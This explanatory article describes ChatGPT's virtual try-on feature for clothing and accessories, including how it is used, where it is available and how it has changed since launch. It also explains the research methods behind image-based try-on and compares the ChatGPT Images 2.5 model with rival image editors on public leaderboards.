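# Virtual try-on for clothing and accessories in ChatGPT

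## What did OpenAI release, and how do people use it?

Virtual try-on software shows how a garment or accessory might look on a particular person. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI added it to the shopping results in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Listings for clothes and accessories now have a "Try on" button. Users who select it and supply a photo get a picture of themselves wearing the item. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) cover try-on in one bullet point and a new way of saving products in another.

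An image model, a program that has learned from a very large number of existing pictures to produce new ones or alter ones it is given, makes the picture. OpenAI's image tool is called ChatGPT Images. At launch, try-ons used ChatGPT Images 2.5, which began reaching users on every plan on 8 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The same model also draws posters and retouches photographs.

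A try-on picture is about how an item looks on a person, including its colour, pattern, cut and drape (the way the cloth hangs). Fit is separate, because it is how a particular size sits on a particular body and depends on the measurements of both. A shopper might learn from a picture that a long grey overcoat suits them and still not know whether to order the medium or the large. OpenAI's instructions include no step for entering a height, a waist measurement or a garment size, and the company warns that the pictures do not guarantee fit.

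### Product listings

A product listing in ChatGPT shows one item with a picture, some details and the available ways to buy it. Listings can appear when a user's question suggests that they want to buy something. OpenAI's help page for shoppers, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, uses the example of a request for dog costumes. ChatGPT picks products that seem relevant to the question. It can also use stored information about the user, such as saved memories or standing instructions, so someone who has said they dislike clowns may see no clown costumes. Prices and product descriptions come from merchants and other outside providers. OpenAI keeps advertisements separate from these results.

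ChatGPT, not the shop, writes some of the text on a listing. Merchants often describe the same product in different ways, so ChatGPT may write a simpler title and description. It also generates labels such as "Budget-friendly", which might mean only that reviewers often mention good value. It summarises reviews from public websites that OpenAI does not verify. Selecting the product may bring up a list of merchants who sell it, and their order depends on factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the item. The price shown first is typically from the first merchant on the list, who may not be the cheapest, and a merchant's price change can take a while to appear.

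The Try on button does not verify the listing or the seller, so a convincing picture of a coat is not evidence that the seller is honest or has the coat in that colour. In *ChatGPT just borrowed one of Google Shopping's best tricks*, an article for the technology site Android Authority, Oberoi (2026) noted recent reports of ChatGPT showing fake stores and advised readers to look into who they are buying from. OpenAI tells shoppers to confirm the final price, the available sizes and colours, and the return policy with the merchant.

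### The steps, and which photograph to use

OpenAI tells users to select the Try on button on a listing, take or upload a selfie, and view the finished picture. Image generation can take a few minutes for complicated requests, according to *Images in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the image tool, but users can do other things in ChatGPT while they wait.

Sources differ on whether a selfie is enough. OpenAI's steps mention only a selfie. In *ChatGPT Introduces Virtual Try-On Feature To See How Clothes Look On You* (2026), the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reports that users can choose either a selfie or a full-body photo. When Oberoi went through the screens, the first press of the button opened a pop-up for taking a selfie or choosing one from the phone's gallery, followed by a prompt for a full-body image.

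That first-hand account is the best evidence of the three, and it explains the other two, which each describe part of the same process. It also fits the settings menu, which has the plural label "Reference photos" and lets the user manage each photo separately. Oberoi did not report whether a user can skip the second request and use only the selfie.

The full-body photo matters for most clothing. A selfie usually shows a face and shoulders, which is enough for sunglasses or a hat. To show a full-length coat using only a selfie, the model would have to make up the rest of the shopper's body, and the shopper would learn little about how the coat looks on them.

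ChatGPT saves the reference photo for later try-ons, and the user can replace or delete it in Settings, under Personalization.

### Trying on items from elsewhere

The button appears only on ChatGPT's own listings. Shoppers can also try on items they find elsewhere by uploading a picture in an ordinary conversation and asking ChatGPT to show how the garment or accessory could look on them. A screenshot is enough, according to Free Press Journal.

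Oberoi, a reporter, tried the feature in Canada, and the resulting article appeared just after midnight Eastern time on the night of the release. When Oberoi gave ChatGPT a link to an overcoat, it produced a picture of Oberoi wearing the coat, although OpenAI's official instructions mention uploaded pictures but not links. Oberoi also shared a photo of an outfit and asked for similar products to buy and a try-on, and ChatGPT supplied both.

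Oberoi thought this combination was the feature's main strength. A shopper can start with a look they admire, get similar items they can buy, and see those items on themselves without leaving the conversation. These items are substitutes for the ones in the original photo, though, and may differ in cloth or cut. Someone who wants the exact item in the photo still has to find out who sells it.

The test records only one person's experience with a few requests on the first day. Oberoi published the pictures but did not report comparing them with the real clothes, so the article is good evidence that these routes work but weak evidence of how closely the pictures match the clothes.

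Other uses are less well documented. Free Press Journal, relying on the technology outlet Digit, reports that ChatGPT can put together an outfit from a described style or identify the clothes in a photo of a celebrity.

### Favorites and the Library

The October release also let users save products. Selecting the bookmark icon on a product adds it to a list called Favorites, and selecting the filled bookmark removes it. Users can create folders too, for instance one for a wedding and another for winter coats. Favorites and folders are in the ChatGPT Library, which also holds saved material such as flashcards. Users can save products other than clothing, such as kettles, in the same way.

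Free Press Journal reports that saved items appear alongside the try-on pictures so that shoppers can compare them later, but OpenAI's description of Favorites covers only products and folders. OpenAI's general rule is that ChatGPT automatically saves every image a user creates under Images, and users delete an image by deleting the conversation in which they made it. This rule probably applies to try-on pictures too. If so, removing a jacket from Favorites does not delete the picture of the user wearing it.

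Two days before the try-on release, OpenAI introduced Space, an area for shared documents and files that replaces the Library for accounts that have it. Eligible subscribers to the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got it first. In early December, OpenAI's shopping instructions still directed everyone to the Library, so some paying customers may have to search for their saved products.

### Availability

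OpenAI describes the feature as available in ChatGPT "on mobile and web", so accounts that mention only the mobile app are incomplete. Oberoi had it on both. Schwartz (2026) reported the same on launch day in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Adds Virtually Try On Clothing & Accessories*, for the site Search Engine Roundtable, as did Walk-Morris (2026) on 9 October in *Virtual try on launches on ChatGPT*, a brief for the trade publication Retail Dive. OpenAI does not list its desktop app for macOS and Windows as supporting try-on. It did list desktop when it released Images 2.5, so the omission may be deliberate.

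A free account is probably enough to use virtual try-on. OpenAI does not name a required subscription plan, and ChatGPT Images is open to all tiers, including the free one. OpenAI also tends to state such restrictions where they exist. For example, when it added audio uploads on 6 October, it limited them to paid subscriptions. However, this is an inference from the lack of a stated restriction, and OpenAI has not promised free users any particular number of try-ons.

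OpenAI does not list the countries where try-on is or isn't available, although it does so for other products. On 2 October, for example, it extended its personal finance tool to free users only in the United States. Free Press Journal describes the try-on rollout as worldwide, while Oberoi could confirm only Canada and presumed that the United States had the feature too. A worldwide release is the most natural reading, but shoppers can be sure the feature is available in their country only by looking for the button.

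OpenAI's instructions for try-on do not include a minimum age either. The company sets one for some other features, such as its always-on agents, which it restricts to users aged 18 and older. Before some uploads, users of the teen version of ChatGPT may see a reminder not to share sensitive personal information. According to OpenAI, a parent or guardian with a linked account may also be able to control whether the teenager can create or edit images. Since the Try on button uses the same image tool, switching off image creation should disable it, but OpenAI does not mention try-on in its description of these controls.

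### Changes since the launch

The basic steps were the same in early December as on 1 October, but OpenAI had released a new image model on 4 November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), it generates images 50% faster than before. According to the November entry of OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it is also better at preserving details from one edit to the next, such as a character's outfit when the background changes.

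That sounds useful for clothes, though the November entry does not mention try-on. According to the shopping instructions, the pictures come from "ChatGPT Images", with no version number given. The newer model may well produce them now. If so, October tests like Oberoi's used an earlier version of the feature.

The same update added "saved reference images", whose name is easily confused with try-on's reference photos. This feature lets a user store a picture under a label and use it in later chats. In OpenAI's example, a user saves a photo of a dog as Pepper and then asks for a watercolour of @Pepper without uploading the photo again. The reference photos for try-on are pictures of the shopper and have their own page in Settings. OpenAI has not said whether the two collections are connected, so a person who wants to remove a photo of themselves from ChatGPT would do well to check both.

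## How can software show a garment on a person in a photograph?

Virtual try-on software usually starts with a picture of a person and a picture of a garment. It has to produce a third picture, in which the same person wears the garment, in the same pose and in front of the same background. Many older systems built three-dimensional models of the body and the cloth, which required depth cameras or other costly measurements. Han, Wu and colleagues (2017) used only flat photographs in *VITON*. They wanted to keep the person's body and pose unchanged and have the garment change shape naturally, with its colour, texture and logo still clearly visible.

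### Why the task is hard

Suppose a shopper wants to see how a striped T-shirt with a small logo would look on them. The shop's picture shows the T-shirt lying flat, while the shopper's photo shows them in a thick jumper with one arm across their chest. The software has to curve the stripes around the body, add creases near the arm, and hide the part of the shirt behind it. The jumper covers the shopper's forearms and hides the shape of their waist, so the software has to guess how both look, without any information about details such as a scar on the forearm.

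Training data is another problem. The ideal example would include a photo of a person wearing the jumper, a photo of the same person in the same pose wearing the T-shirt, and the shop's picture of the T-shirt. Such sets are scarce because people move when they change clothes and shops have little reason to take the extra photo. Shopping websites do have plenty of simpler pairs, which consist of a product picture and a photo of a model wearing the product.

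Those pairs need preparation, because a network that receives a photo of a model already wearing the T-shirt and has to output that same photo can succeed by copying. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn in *Toward Characteristic-Preserving Image-based Virtual Try-On Network* (2018) that a network trained this way does badly on new combinations of person and garment. Han and colleagues avoided this by removing the clothes from the model's photo, keeping the information about the person, and training the network to put the garment back. The original photo serves as the correct answer. When a shopper uses the system, it removes the jumper in the same way and fills in the T-shirt.

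### Warping and blending

VITON first reduces the photo of the person to information that depends as little as possible on their clothes. It keeps the positions of 18 body points, the face and hair, and a body outline of 16 by 12 pixels. The outline is coarse because a sharp one could conflict with the shape of the new garment.

A neural network combines this information with the product picture and draws a rough image of the person in the garment. It also produces a mask, a map of the pixels that the garment should cover. The rough image has the right pose but lacks the logo and fine patterns.

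To recover them, the program returns to the product picture and warps it, or bends it, to match the mask. It uses a thin-plate spline, a formula that moves a set of points to new positions and stretches everything between them smoothly, as if the picture were on a thin, flexible sheet. A second network then works out how to blend the warped garment with the rough image at each pixel:

final pixel = α × warped garment + (1 − α) × rough image

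α lies between 0 and 1. In the middle of the T-shirt it might be 0.95, so nearly all of the pixel comes from the shop's picture, preserving the logo. It should be close to 0 where hair falls over the shoulder. Han and colleagues trained the network to use as much of the warped garment as possible and to avoid abrupt changes in α.

VITON calculated the warp by comparing the outline of the product with the predicted mask, which was slow and depended on the mask being right. CP-VTON, by Wang and colleagues, uses a network to predict the warp directly. It outputs 50 numbers, the horizontal and vertical shifts of a five-by-five grid of points. In training, the program compares the warped garment with the same garment on the real model and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

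After warping the shirt, CP-VTON still has to blend it into the photo. Pasting the warped shirt directly onto the photo preserves the print, but it leaves unnatural edges and can cover the person's hair or arms. Redrawing everything with one network gives smoother edges, but Wang and colleagues found that even a slight misalignment could blur the result.

A grid of 25 points cannot describe every fold, so later systems estimated a separate shift for each pixel. Pictures also became larger, from 256 by 192 pixels in VITON to 1024 by 768 in a 2021 successor, VITON-HD. However, moving pixels cannot reveal a part of the garment that the product picture doesn't show. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *TryOnDiffusion* that these methods handle hidden areas and large changes of shape poorly, and that even a powerful blending model has trouble correcting the resulting errors.

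### How a diffusion model makes a picture

TryOnDiffusion is a diffusion model, a type of image model that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this could produce high-quality images. To train such a model, a program takes real photographs and adds a known amount of noise to each pixel:

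xₜ = √(aₜ) · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · e

Here x₀ is the pixel's original value, rescaled from the usual brightness range of 0 to 255 to a range of −1 to 1. The noise, e, is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The value aₜ controls how much of the original remains at step t. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, it fell from almost 1 to almost 0 over 1,000 steps.

Suppose a bright pixel has x₀ = 0.8, which is about 230 on the ordinary brightness scale. If aₜ is 0.25 and e is −0.4, the noisy value is √0.25 × 0.8 + √0.75 × (−0.4). That is roughly 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.4, or about 0.05, which is a middling grey.

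The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and estimates e for every pixel. The program added the noise itself, so it can check each estimate exactly. With a correct estimate, subtracting the noise term from 0.05 gives 0.4, and dividing by 0.5 recovers the original value of 0.8. If the network estimated −0.3 instead of −0.4, the recovered value would be about 0.63, which is visibly darker.

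The network can't estimate the noise in a grey pixel from that pixel alone, so it also has to use the surrounding pixels and patterns it learned from other photographs. For example, a single dark speck on a plain white sleeve is probably noise, but a row of dark specks may be stitching.

The program starts a new picture from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the program removes a little of it and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Without further guidance, this would produce a plausible picture of a random person, so a try-on model also receives information about the person and the garment at every step. *Voost* (2025) describes the standard inputs as a picture of the garment and a partly masked photo of the person, sometimes with a map of the pose.

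Many newer models mix the picture and the noise in a simpler way. One is *Oxygen-TryOn* (2026), from the Chinese online retailer JD, which uses this formula:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · e

Halfway through, at t = 0.5, the same bright pixel and the same noise give 0.2. The network learns to predict the difference e − x₀, here −1.2, which points from the clean value to the noise. The program makes a picture by moving in the opposite direction.

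### Where the garment enters

Zhu and colleagues linked two networks. One processes the noisy picture together with a photo of the person with the clothes erased. The other turns the garment picture into features, which are lists of numbers representing the contents of each small patch, such as a stripe or the edge of a collar.

The garment's features enter the developing picture through a calculation called cross-attention:

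Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q holds features from the picture being generated, and K and V hold features from the garment. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for how well each patch of the person matches each patch of the garment. Dividing the scores by the square root of d, the length of each feature list, keeps them in a manageable range. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network uses them to mix the garment features in V. A patch on the shopper's left shoulder might take most of its mixture from the left shoulder of the T-shirt and a little from the sleeve.

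This matching has the same effect as a warp, although the program never calculates where to move each pixel. Zhu and colleagues also tried the more usual method of stacking the garment picture on top of the noisy one, which pairs each pixel with the one at the same position in the other picture. This method preserved less detail when the pose or body shape changed a lot. Warping and blending in separate steps caused faults around the garment's edges, so their final model does both at once.

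The model was trained on 4 million pairs of photographs, each showing the same person in the same garment in two different poses. One photo supplied the garment and the other supplied the person, so nobody had to hold the same pose in two outfits. The model first makes a picture 128 pixels wide, then enlarges it to 256 pixels and finally to 1,024. Generating a batch of four pictures took about 18 seconds on four of Google's specialised chips. Most of the photos had plain backgrounds, and the work covered only upper-body clothing.

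*CatVTON* (Chong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) removed the separate garment network. The program compresses the two pictures and places them side by side to form one wide image. The diffusion network can relate any part of this image to any other, so details of the T-shirt can pass from one half to the other. At the end, the program keeps only the half with the person.

CatVTON started from a model that had already learned to generate and edit images, and it needed much less training. Chong and colleagues adjusted only about 50 million of its 899 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), using about 73,000 examples. A good general model apparently already contains much of the information about cloth, bodies and light that try-on requires.

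Other researchers have returned to using one network. *1-2-1* (2025) argues that a second network needs too much computing power for long or high-resolution videos, and uses a single network for both pictures and video. The *Voost* model can also work in reverse, producing a picture of the garment from a photo of someone wearing it. To save time, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) designed a model that removes the noise in fewer steps (*FDM-MFVT*).

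### Masks, and how to do without them

In many diffusion systems, a mask marks the part of the photo that the model may repaint. The program can copy everything outside the mask from the original, which helps preserve the face and background. To make the mask, the program often uses a human parser, which is software that labels each pixel as arm, sleeve, hair and so on.

*Style-Instructed Mask-Free Virtual Try On* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon project, reports that mask-based methods are very sensitive to the quality of the mask and often misplace the garment or leave visible faults.

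Even an accurate mask may be the wrong size for the new garment. One that closely follows the jumper leaves its bulky outline in the photo, and the model may give the T-shirt the same shape. A mask that covers only a waist-length top leaves no room for a long overcoat. Zhu and colleagues found that existing ways of removing clothes left traces of loose garments, so they blanked out the whole box around the person and pasted back the head, hands and lower body. This removed the old clothes more thoroughly, but also tattoos, muscle shape and some accessories.

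A mask-free model receives the whole photo and identifies which area to change. Because the photo still shows details such as a tattoo on a bare arm, the model can keep them. But training one requires before-and-after pictures, which hardly exist.

To train their mask-free model, Chong and colleagues took a real photo of someone in, say, a red blouse and used their mask-based model to dress that person in a different garment. The mask-free model then received this artificial picture and the product picture of the red blouse, and had to reproduce the real photo. This order keeps any flaws in the artificial picture in the input, so the model learns to produce something that looks like a real photograph.

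Researchers now commonly train mask-free models on such artificial pairs, and Liu and colleagues have assembled 30,000 of them for this purpose. According to *BooM-VVT* (2026), researchers have mainly shown that the approach works for still pictures. Video is harder because the garment has to look the same from one frame to the next.

Without a mask, the model redraws the whole photo, so it can change things the shopper didn't ask it to change, such as the face or a hand.

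### How accessories differ from clothes

Software that adds sunglasses to a photo has to put them in the right place, at the right size and angle, with the arms hidden behind the hair. It doesn't have to generate folds, because sunglasses don't drape. A T-shirt usually replaces another top, which a parser can find, but a photo of a bareheaded person has no existing hat to show where the new one should go.

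Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *OmniTry* that hats, ties and many other accessories have plenty of product pictures but few matching photos of people wearing them. They therefore taught their model where items go on a person before teaching it to copy a particular product.

An AI model listed and described the items people were wearing or carrying in ordinary photos, distinguishing, for instance, between wearing sunglasses and holding them. Other software found each item and erased it. The try-on model then had to paint the item back from the written description, with no mask to show where it had been.

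The first attempts went wrong because the model had learned to detect faint traces left by the erasing software. It put items back in almost exactly their original positions, even where several positions would have been reasonable, and it often added nothing to normal photos, which had no such traces.

Feng and colleagues fixed this by mixing a little noise into the whole erased picture, using the simpler formula above with t = 0.2, and having another model remove the noise. This slightly repainted everything, so the erased area no longer stood out. They also put the same repainted background into the picture that served as the correct answer, so that only the item differed between the two.

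Once the model could place items, the researchers trained it on real pairs of product pictures and photos of people wearing the product. It quickly learned to copy a product's appearance, even from few examples. They tested the finished system on 12 types of item, including clothes, rings, belts, bags and glasses.

### Giving the job to a general image editor

For a try-on, a general image editor, which is not built only for clothing, receives a photo of the person, a picture of the garment and a written instruction. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) describes using several editors this way, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. The instruction names the type of garment to add and describes what the person is wearing now in about five to seven words. This description helps identify the area to change, as a mask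 would.

An instruction like "replace the top" is ambiguous if the shopper is wearing an open jacket over a shirt. *Beyond Global Realism* (2026) describes a system in which another AI model writes the instructions under fixed rules. When someone is wearing several layers, the system replaces only the outermost one. When someone is holding a garment on a hanger, it replaces that garment and leaves the person's clothes unchanged.

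JD has published an unusually detailed account of how an editor, Oxygen-TryOn, can follow such instructions. A typical instruction asks for an item from one picture to be put on the person in another, "keeping the subject's posture, face, and body shape unchanged". A language model that can also process images interprets the instruction and both pictures to determine which item goes where. A separate component compresses the pictures while keeping details such as fabric texture and small logos. The main network then removes noise from the new picture, using clean versions of the originals as a reference.

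The same method works for shoes, bags, hats and jewellery, and for several items at once. JD's underlying editor was trained to handle at most four reference pictures, and complicated outfits that need five or more remain difficult.

Oxygen-TryOn is also a specialised try-on model, which JD made by training a general image editor further on clothing and accessories. The company filtered more than 50 million images and used other models to generate missing examples. After training the model on these, JD trained it further using scores for the try-on pictures it generated. Some scores came from a model trained on about 100,000 human comparisons, and others came from Google's Gemini.

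JD averaged the Gemini scores using the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one score is very low. Suppose a picture gets 10 out of 10 for following the instruction and 10 for preserving the face, but only 1 for copying the item. The ordinary average would be 7, but the harmonic mean is 2.5.

This extra training appears to help. In JD's own tests of product photos, the share of usable pictures rose from 68% to 87%. General editors also have weaknesses that follow from how they work. *Garments2Look* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Nano Banana had no built-in way to repaint only a marked area and no precise control over pose. *PROMO* (2026) found colour mismatches and visible faults in try-ons from that model and two others. Even so, three fashion experts who compared results from two specialised models and three general editors for *Garments2Look* preferred Nano Banana's in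 66% of cases.

ChatGPT's try-on tool seems most similar to this approach, since ChatGPT Images is a general image editor, but OpenAI has not explained how the tool makes its pictures. It may not use diffusion. OpenAI (2025) described an earlier ChatGPT image generator as autoregressive, meaning that it built a picture in sequence, with each part depending on the parts before it. OpenAI declined to say what type of model Images 2.0 was, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

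## What does the ChatGPT Images 2.5 model contribute?

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026, about three weeks before it added the Try on button. OpenAI says the model is better than Images 2.0 at preserving the people in uploaded photos, changing only what the user asks for, and keeping earlier changes over a series of edits. It also says it has cut the wait between a request and the finished picture by up to 50%. The announcement includes example pictures of the editing improvements but no figures for how often edits go wrong.

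### Why the improvements matter for try-on

Whether a mustard coat suits someone depends partly on their skin tone, hair and build. If the model slims the shopper or lightens their skin while changing the coat, the picture is misleading even if the coat is rendered perfectly.

The rest of the photo should also stay the same. A shopper may want to know whether the coat goes with boots they already own, and they can't tell from the picture if the model has changed the boots.

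If the shopper adds a scarf and then asks to see the coat unbuttoned, each picture becomes the starting point for the next, so small errors can build up until the collar no longer matches that of the coat being sold. Images 2.5 also lets users place comments on a picture, so the shopper could mark the scarf instead of describing it.

OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* for developers is more cautious, warning that repeated edits can still change details the user wanted to keep. If every pixel in part of a picture must stay the same, OpenAI recommends copying the edited area into the original photo. This would keep the shopper's real face in a try-on, but OpenAI has not said whether the Try on button works this way.

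The guide also has a clothing example, in which the model receives a photo of a woman and three pictures of clothes. Most of the instruction is a list of things not to change, including her face, skin tone, body shape, pose and hairstyle. The model must also fit the clothes "naturally to her existing pose and body geometry". An instruction like that could make a coat look the right size even if the real one would be too tight. People who press the Try on button don't write an instruction, so OpenAI's software presumably supplies one, but the company has not published it.

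Speed matters most to shoppers who compare many items. If each picture takes a minute, generating pictures of six coats one after another takes six minutes, and halving the wait saves three. However, "up to 50%" is the largest reduction, not the average. OpenAI tells developers to time their own tasks because results vary with the instruction, the input pictures, the output size and the quality setting.

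### Earlier versions

ChatGPT's current line of image models began in early 2025 with image generation in GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chatbot models. The feature quickly went viral and reportedly brought ChatGPT millions of new users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. In April 2025, OpenAI released the same technology under the name gpt-image-1 through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models.

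OpenAI was already promoting try-on when it released GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025. In *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), OpenAI promised "more believable clothing and hairstyle try-ons" and pictures up to four times faster. It also promised that the model would change only what the user asked for and keep people's appearance consistent, and it made almost the same promise about Images 2.5 nine months later. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that results were still imperfect, so the later promise is best understood as a claim of further improvement.

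Images 2.0 followed on 21 April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes improvements in general knowledge, following instructions and drawing dense text. In a new "thinking mode", the system could search the web and reason about a request before producing the picture. A less prominent change, which may have mattered more for try-on, was that the API version always used high fidelity to the pictures developers supplied. GPT Image 1.5 had let them choose low or high.

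### Flare and Sunburst

Developers can choose between two versions of Images 2.5. GPT-Image-2.5 Flare is smaller and faster, and OpenAI recommends it for most uses. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst takes longer but gives more control over edits. OpenAI's *Image generation*, another guide for developers, recommends Sunburst "where editing precision matters most", which seems to include try-on.

OpenAI says in its launch announcement that Flare produces higher-quality images than GPT Image 2, the API version of Images 2.0. In its prompting guide, however, it calls Flare's quality "comparable" and claims higher quality only for Sunburst.

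OpenAI charges the same price for both versions, by the token, which is a small unit of text or image data. A million tokens cost $5 for text input, $8 for image input and $30 for image output. These rates are the same as for GPT Image 2, according to OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 Flare*, and OpenAI kept them for Images 2.6 in November. ChatGPT users don't pay per token, but a shop that built its own try-on tool with these models would.

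The cost of a picture depends on how many tokens it uses. *GPT Image 2.5 API*, from Segmind, a company that sells access to image models, reports tests of five combinations of size and quality. Flare and Sunburst cost the same in every one. The pictures used between 200 and 3,340 output tokens, or roughly 0.6 to 10 cents each at OpenAI's prices. A developer who chooses Sunburst for its extra precision therefore waits longer for each picture but is charged the same.

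Segmind also found that the new models used about a quarter as many tokens as GPT Image 2 at the same quality settings. Much of this difference seems to come from a change of labels. GPT Image 2 had low, medium and high settings, and OpenAI added "xhigh" and "max" above them for version 2.5. After 41 successful test calls, the company Tosea concluded that the quality scale had shifted by two steps. A contributor to *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, likewise found that "max" uses as many tokens as "high" did before.

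The relabelling could also explain part of the speed gain if OpenAI compared the two models at settings with the same name. OpenAI has not said which settings it used.

### Comparisons with other image editors

Public preference rankings provide outside evidence about editing quality. Arena, a website for comparing AI models, shows people two results for the same request without naming the models and asks which they prefer. From many such votes, a program calculates a score for each model. On the usual scale, known as Elo after a chess rating system, the scores predict how often model A would beat model B:

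chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points raises the leader's chance to 64%.

Arena (2026) ranks models separately on edits to a single picture and edits that combine several. Combining pictures is closer to try-on, since the model has to take the person from one picture and the clothing from another. The table shows the leading models for combining pictures on 16 November 2026, with their scores on both rankings.

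| Model | Developer | Several pictures | Single picture |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1,527 | 1,519 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | OpenAI | 1,475 | 1,484 |
| MAI-Image-2.7 | Microsoft | 1,458 | 1,475 |
| GPT-Image-2 (medium) | OpenAI | 1,455 | 1,462 |
| GPT-Image-2.6 Flare (medium) | OpenAI | 1,442 | 1,461 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | Google | 1,432 | 1,427 |
| Krea 3 Ultra | Krea | 1,431 | 1,412 |
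| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | 1,412 | 1,392 |
| Muse Image | Meta | 1,400 | 1,400 |

On tasks that combine several images, Sunburst's 95-point lead over Google's Nano Banana 2.1 means that voters would prefer Sunburst's picture about 63% of the time. Against GPT Image 2, Sunburst would win about 60% of comparisons and Flare about 53%, so "comparable" is a fair description of Flare.

For single-picture edits, the Sunburst version of the newer Images 2.6 scored 1,481 points, 38 fewer than the 2.5 version. Arena tested 2.6 at medium quality and did not list a setting for 2.5, so the difference may not come from the models themselves. A later version of OpenAI's *Image generation* describes a new "complexity" control, which determines how much the 2.6 models plan before drawing. It defaults to high, which OpenAI warns can introduce unwanted changes, and lower settings can suit focused edits.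 OpenAI has not said which setting ChatGPT uses for try-ons.

Arena scores can change considerably after a model launches. In April, Arena scored GPT Image 2 at 1,513 for single-picture edits. By 12 May, the highest score for any OpenAI model was 1,467. Images 2.5 already led when the newsletter The Rundown AI checked on 9 September, but Arena still labelled its entries preliminary. The November scores are more reliable than those early results, and comparisons between models should use scores from the same day.

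Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* also ranks Images 2.5 first. Voters compare two edits made from the same picture and instruction without knowing which model made each. Most of the recent votes come from people recruited through Prolific, a service that finds participants for online studies. In late September 2026, Sunburst had 1,181 points and Flare had 1,162, each with a margin of error of 8 points. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 had 1,135, and Google's best entry, Nano Banana 2, had 1,108.

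The Artificial Analysis ranking also shows how OpenAI's models have improved, because it includes older ones. GPT Image 1 scored 982, GPT Image 1.5 scored 1,102 and GPT Image 2 scored 1,122. The largest gain came with GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025, so much of the editing ability that try-on needs probably existed well before Images 2.5.

The size of each gain is less certain, however. GPT Image 2 led Google's Nano Banana Pro by 125 points in Arena's April scores, but by only 23 points in Artificial Analysis's September scores.

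These results may overstate the quality of the pictures that ChatGPT users receive. Artificial Analysis tested both versions of Images 2.5 at "max" quality and lists a price of about 21 cents per picture, compared with 4 cents for MAI-Image-2.6. OpenAI has not said what quality setting ChatGPT uses, and it has a reason to choose a cheaper one because the feature is free.

The votes also cover far more than clothes, and they measure preference rather than accuracy. A voter might choose the picture with better lighting and overlook a missing button, which could matter more to a shopper.

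Tests by named reviewers add little on this point. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave Sunburst a line chart and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying it. The result showed a raccoon in a lab coat in front of a chart with a readable title and axis labels. Willison published both pictures but did not assess how closely the chart matched the original. A single test without a real person or garment is also weak evidence about try-on.

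### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has revealed little about the model's architecture. Index.vn's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with thinking mode* reports that OpenAI said it had rebuilt Images 2.0 from the ground up and called the result "GPT for images". The phrase suggests a connection with OpenAI's language models, but it does not establish whether Images 2.5 uses diffusion. The prompting guide calls Flare the "small" model and Sunburst the "base" model, but does not give the size of either.

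OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data only in general terms. The data includes public material from the internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. OpenAI does not say whether it trained the model on product pictures matched with photos of people wearing the products.

Such training could make a considerable difference, as it did for JD's Oxygen-TryOn. OpenAI may have done similar training for the Try on button, or it may send the shopper's photo and the product picture to its ordinary model.

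It is also unclear whether try-ons at launch used Flare, Sunburst or both. One contributor to the forum thread believed that ChatGPT normally uses Flare and switches to Sunburst for difficult requests, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The launch announcement offers some support for Flare as the usual choice, because it gives the same 50% speed gain for ChatGPT and Flare and describes Sunburst as slower. If ChatGPT uses Flare for try-ons, Sunburst's scores overstate the quality shoppers get. Based on Arena's ranking for combining pictures, voters would prefer Sunburst to Flare about 57% of the time.

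Users have no dependable way to check which version made an image. One paying subscriber asked for version 2.5 in OpenAI's desktop app and reported that the metadata in the resulting files listed version 2.0. Another user noticed that ChatGPT sometimes replaced a finished picture with a retouched one when reasoning was switched on, and thought the retouching did about as much harm as good. If this happens during a try-on, the retouching could further alter the shopper's face or the coat.

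## How accurate are the pictures, and can they show whether a garment fits?

OpenAI warns that a try-on picture may not show the product or the shopper exactly and does not guarantee fit or size. It tells shoppers to check the merchant's measurements before they buy. The warning includes no figures for how often the pictures are wrong. Researchers have tested OpenAI's earlier image models along with many rivals, and their results are fairly informative about appearance but much less so about fit.

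### How researchers score a try-on

One way to check a try-on picture is to compare it with a real photo of the same person in the same garment. Researchers usually erase the garment from a photo, have an AI model put it back, and measure how close the result is to the original. One measure, SSIM (structural similarity), compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of the two pictures, and identical pictures score 1. Another, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares features that a neural network extracts from each picture, and a lower score means a closer match.

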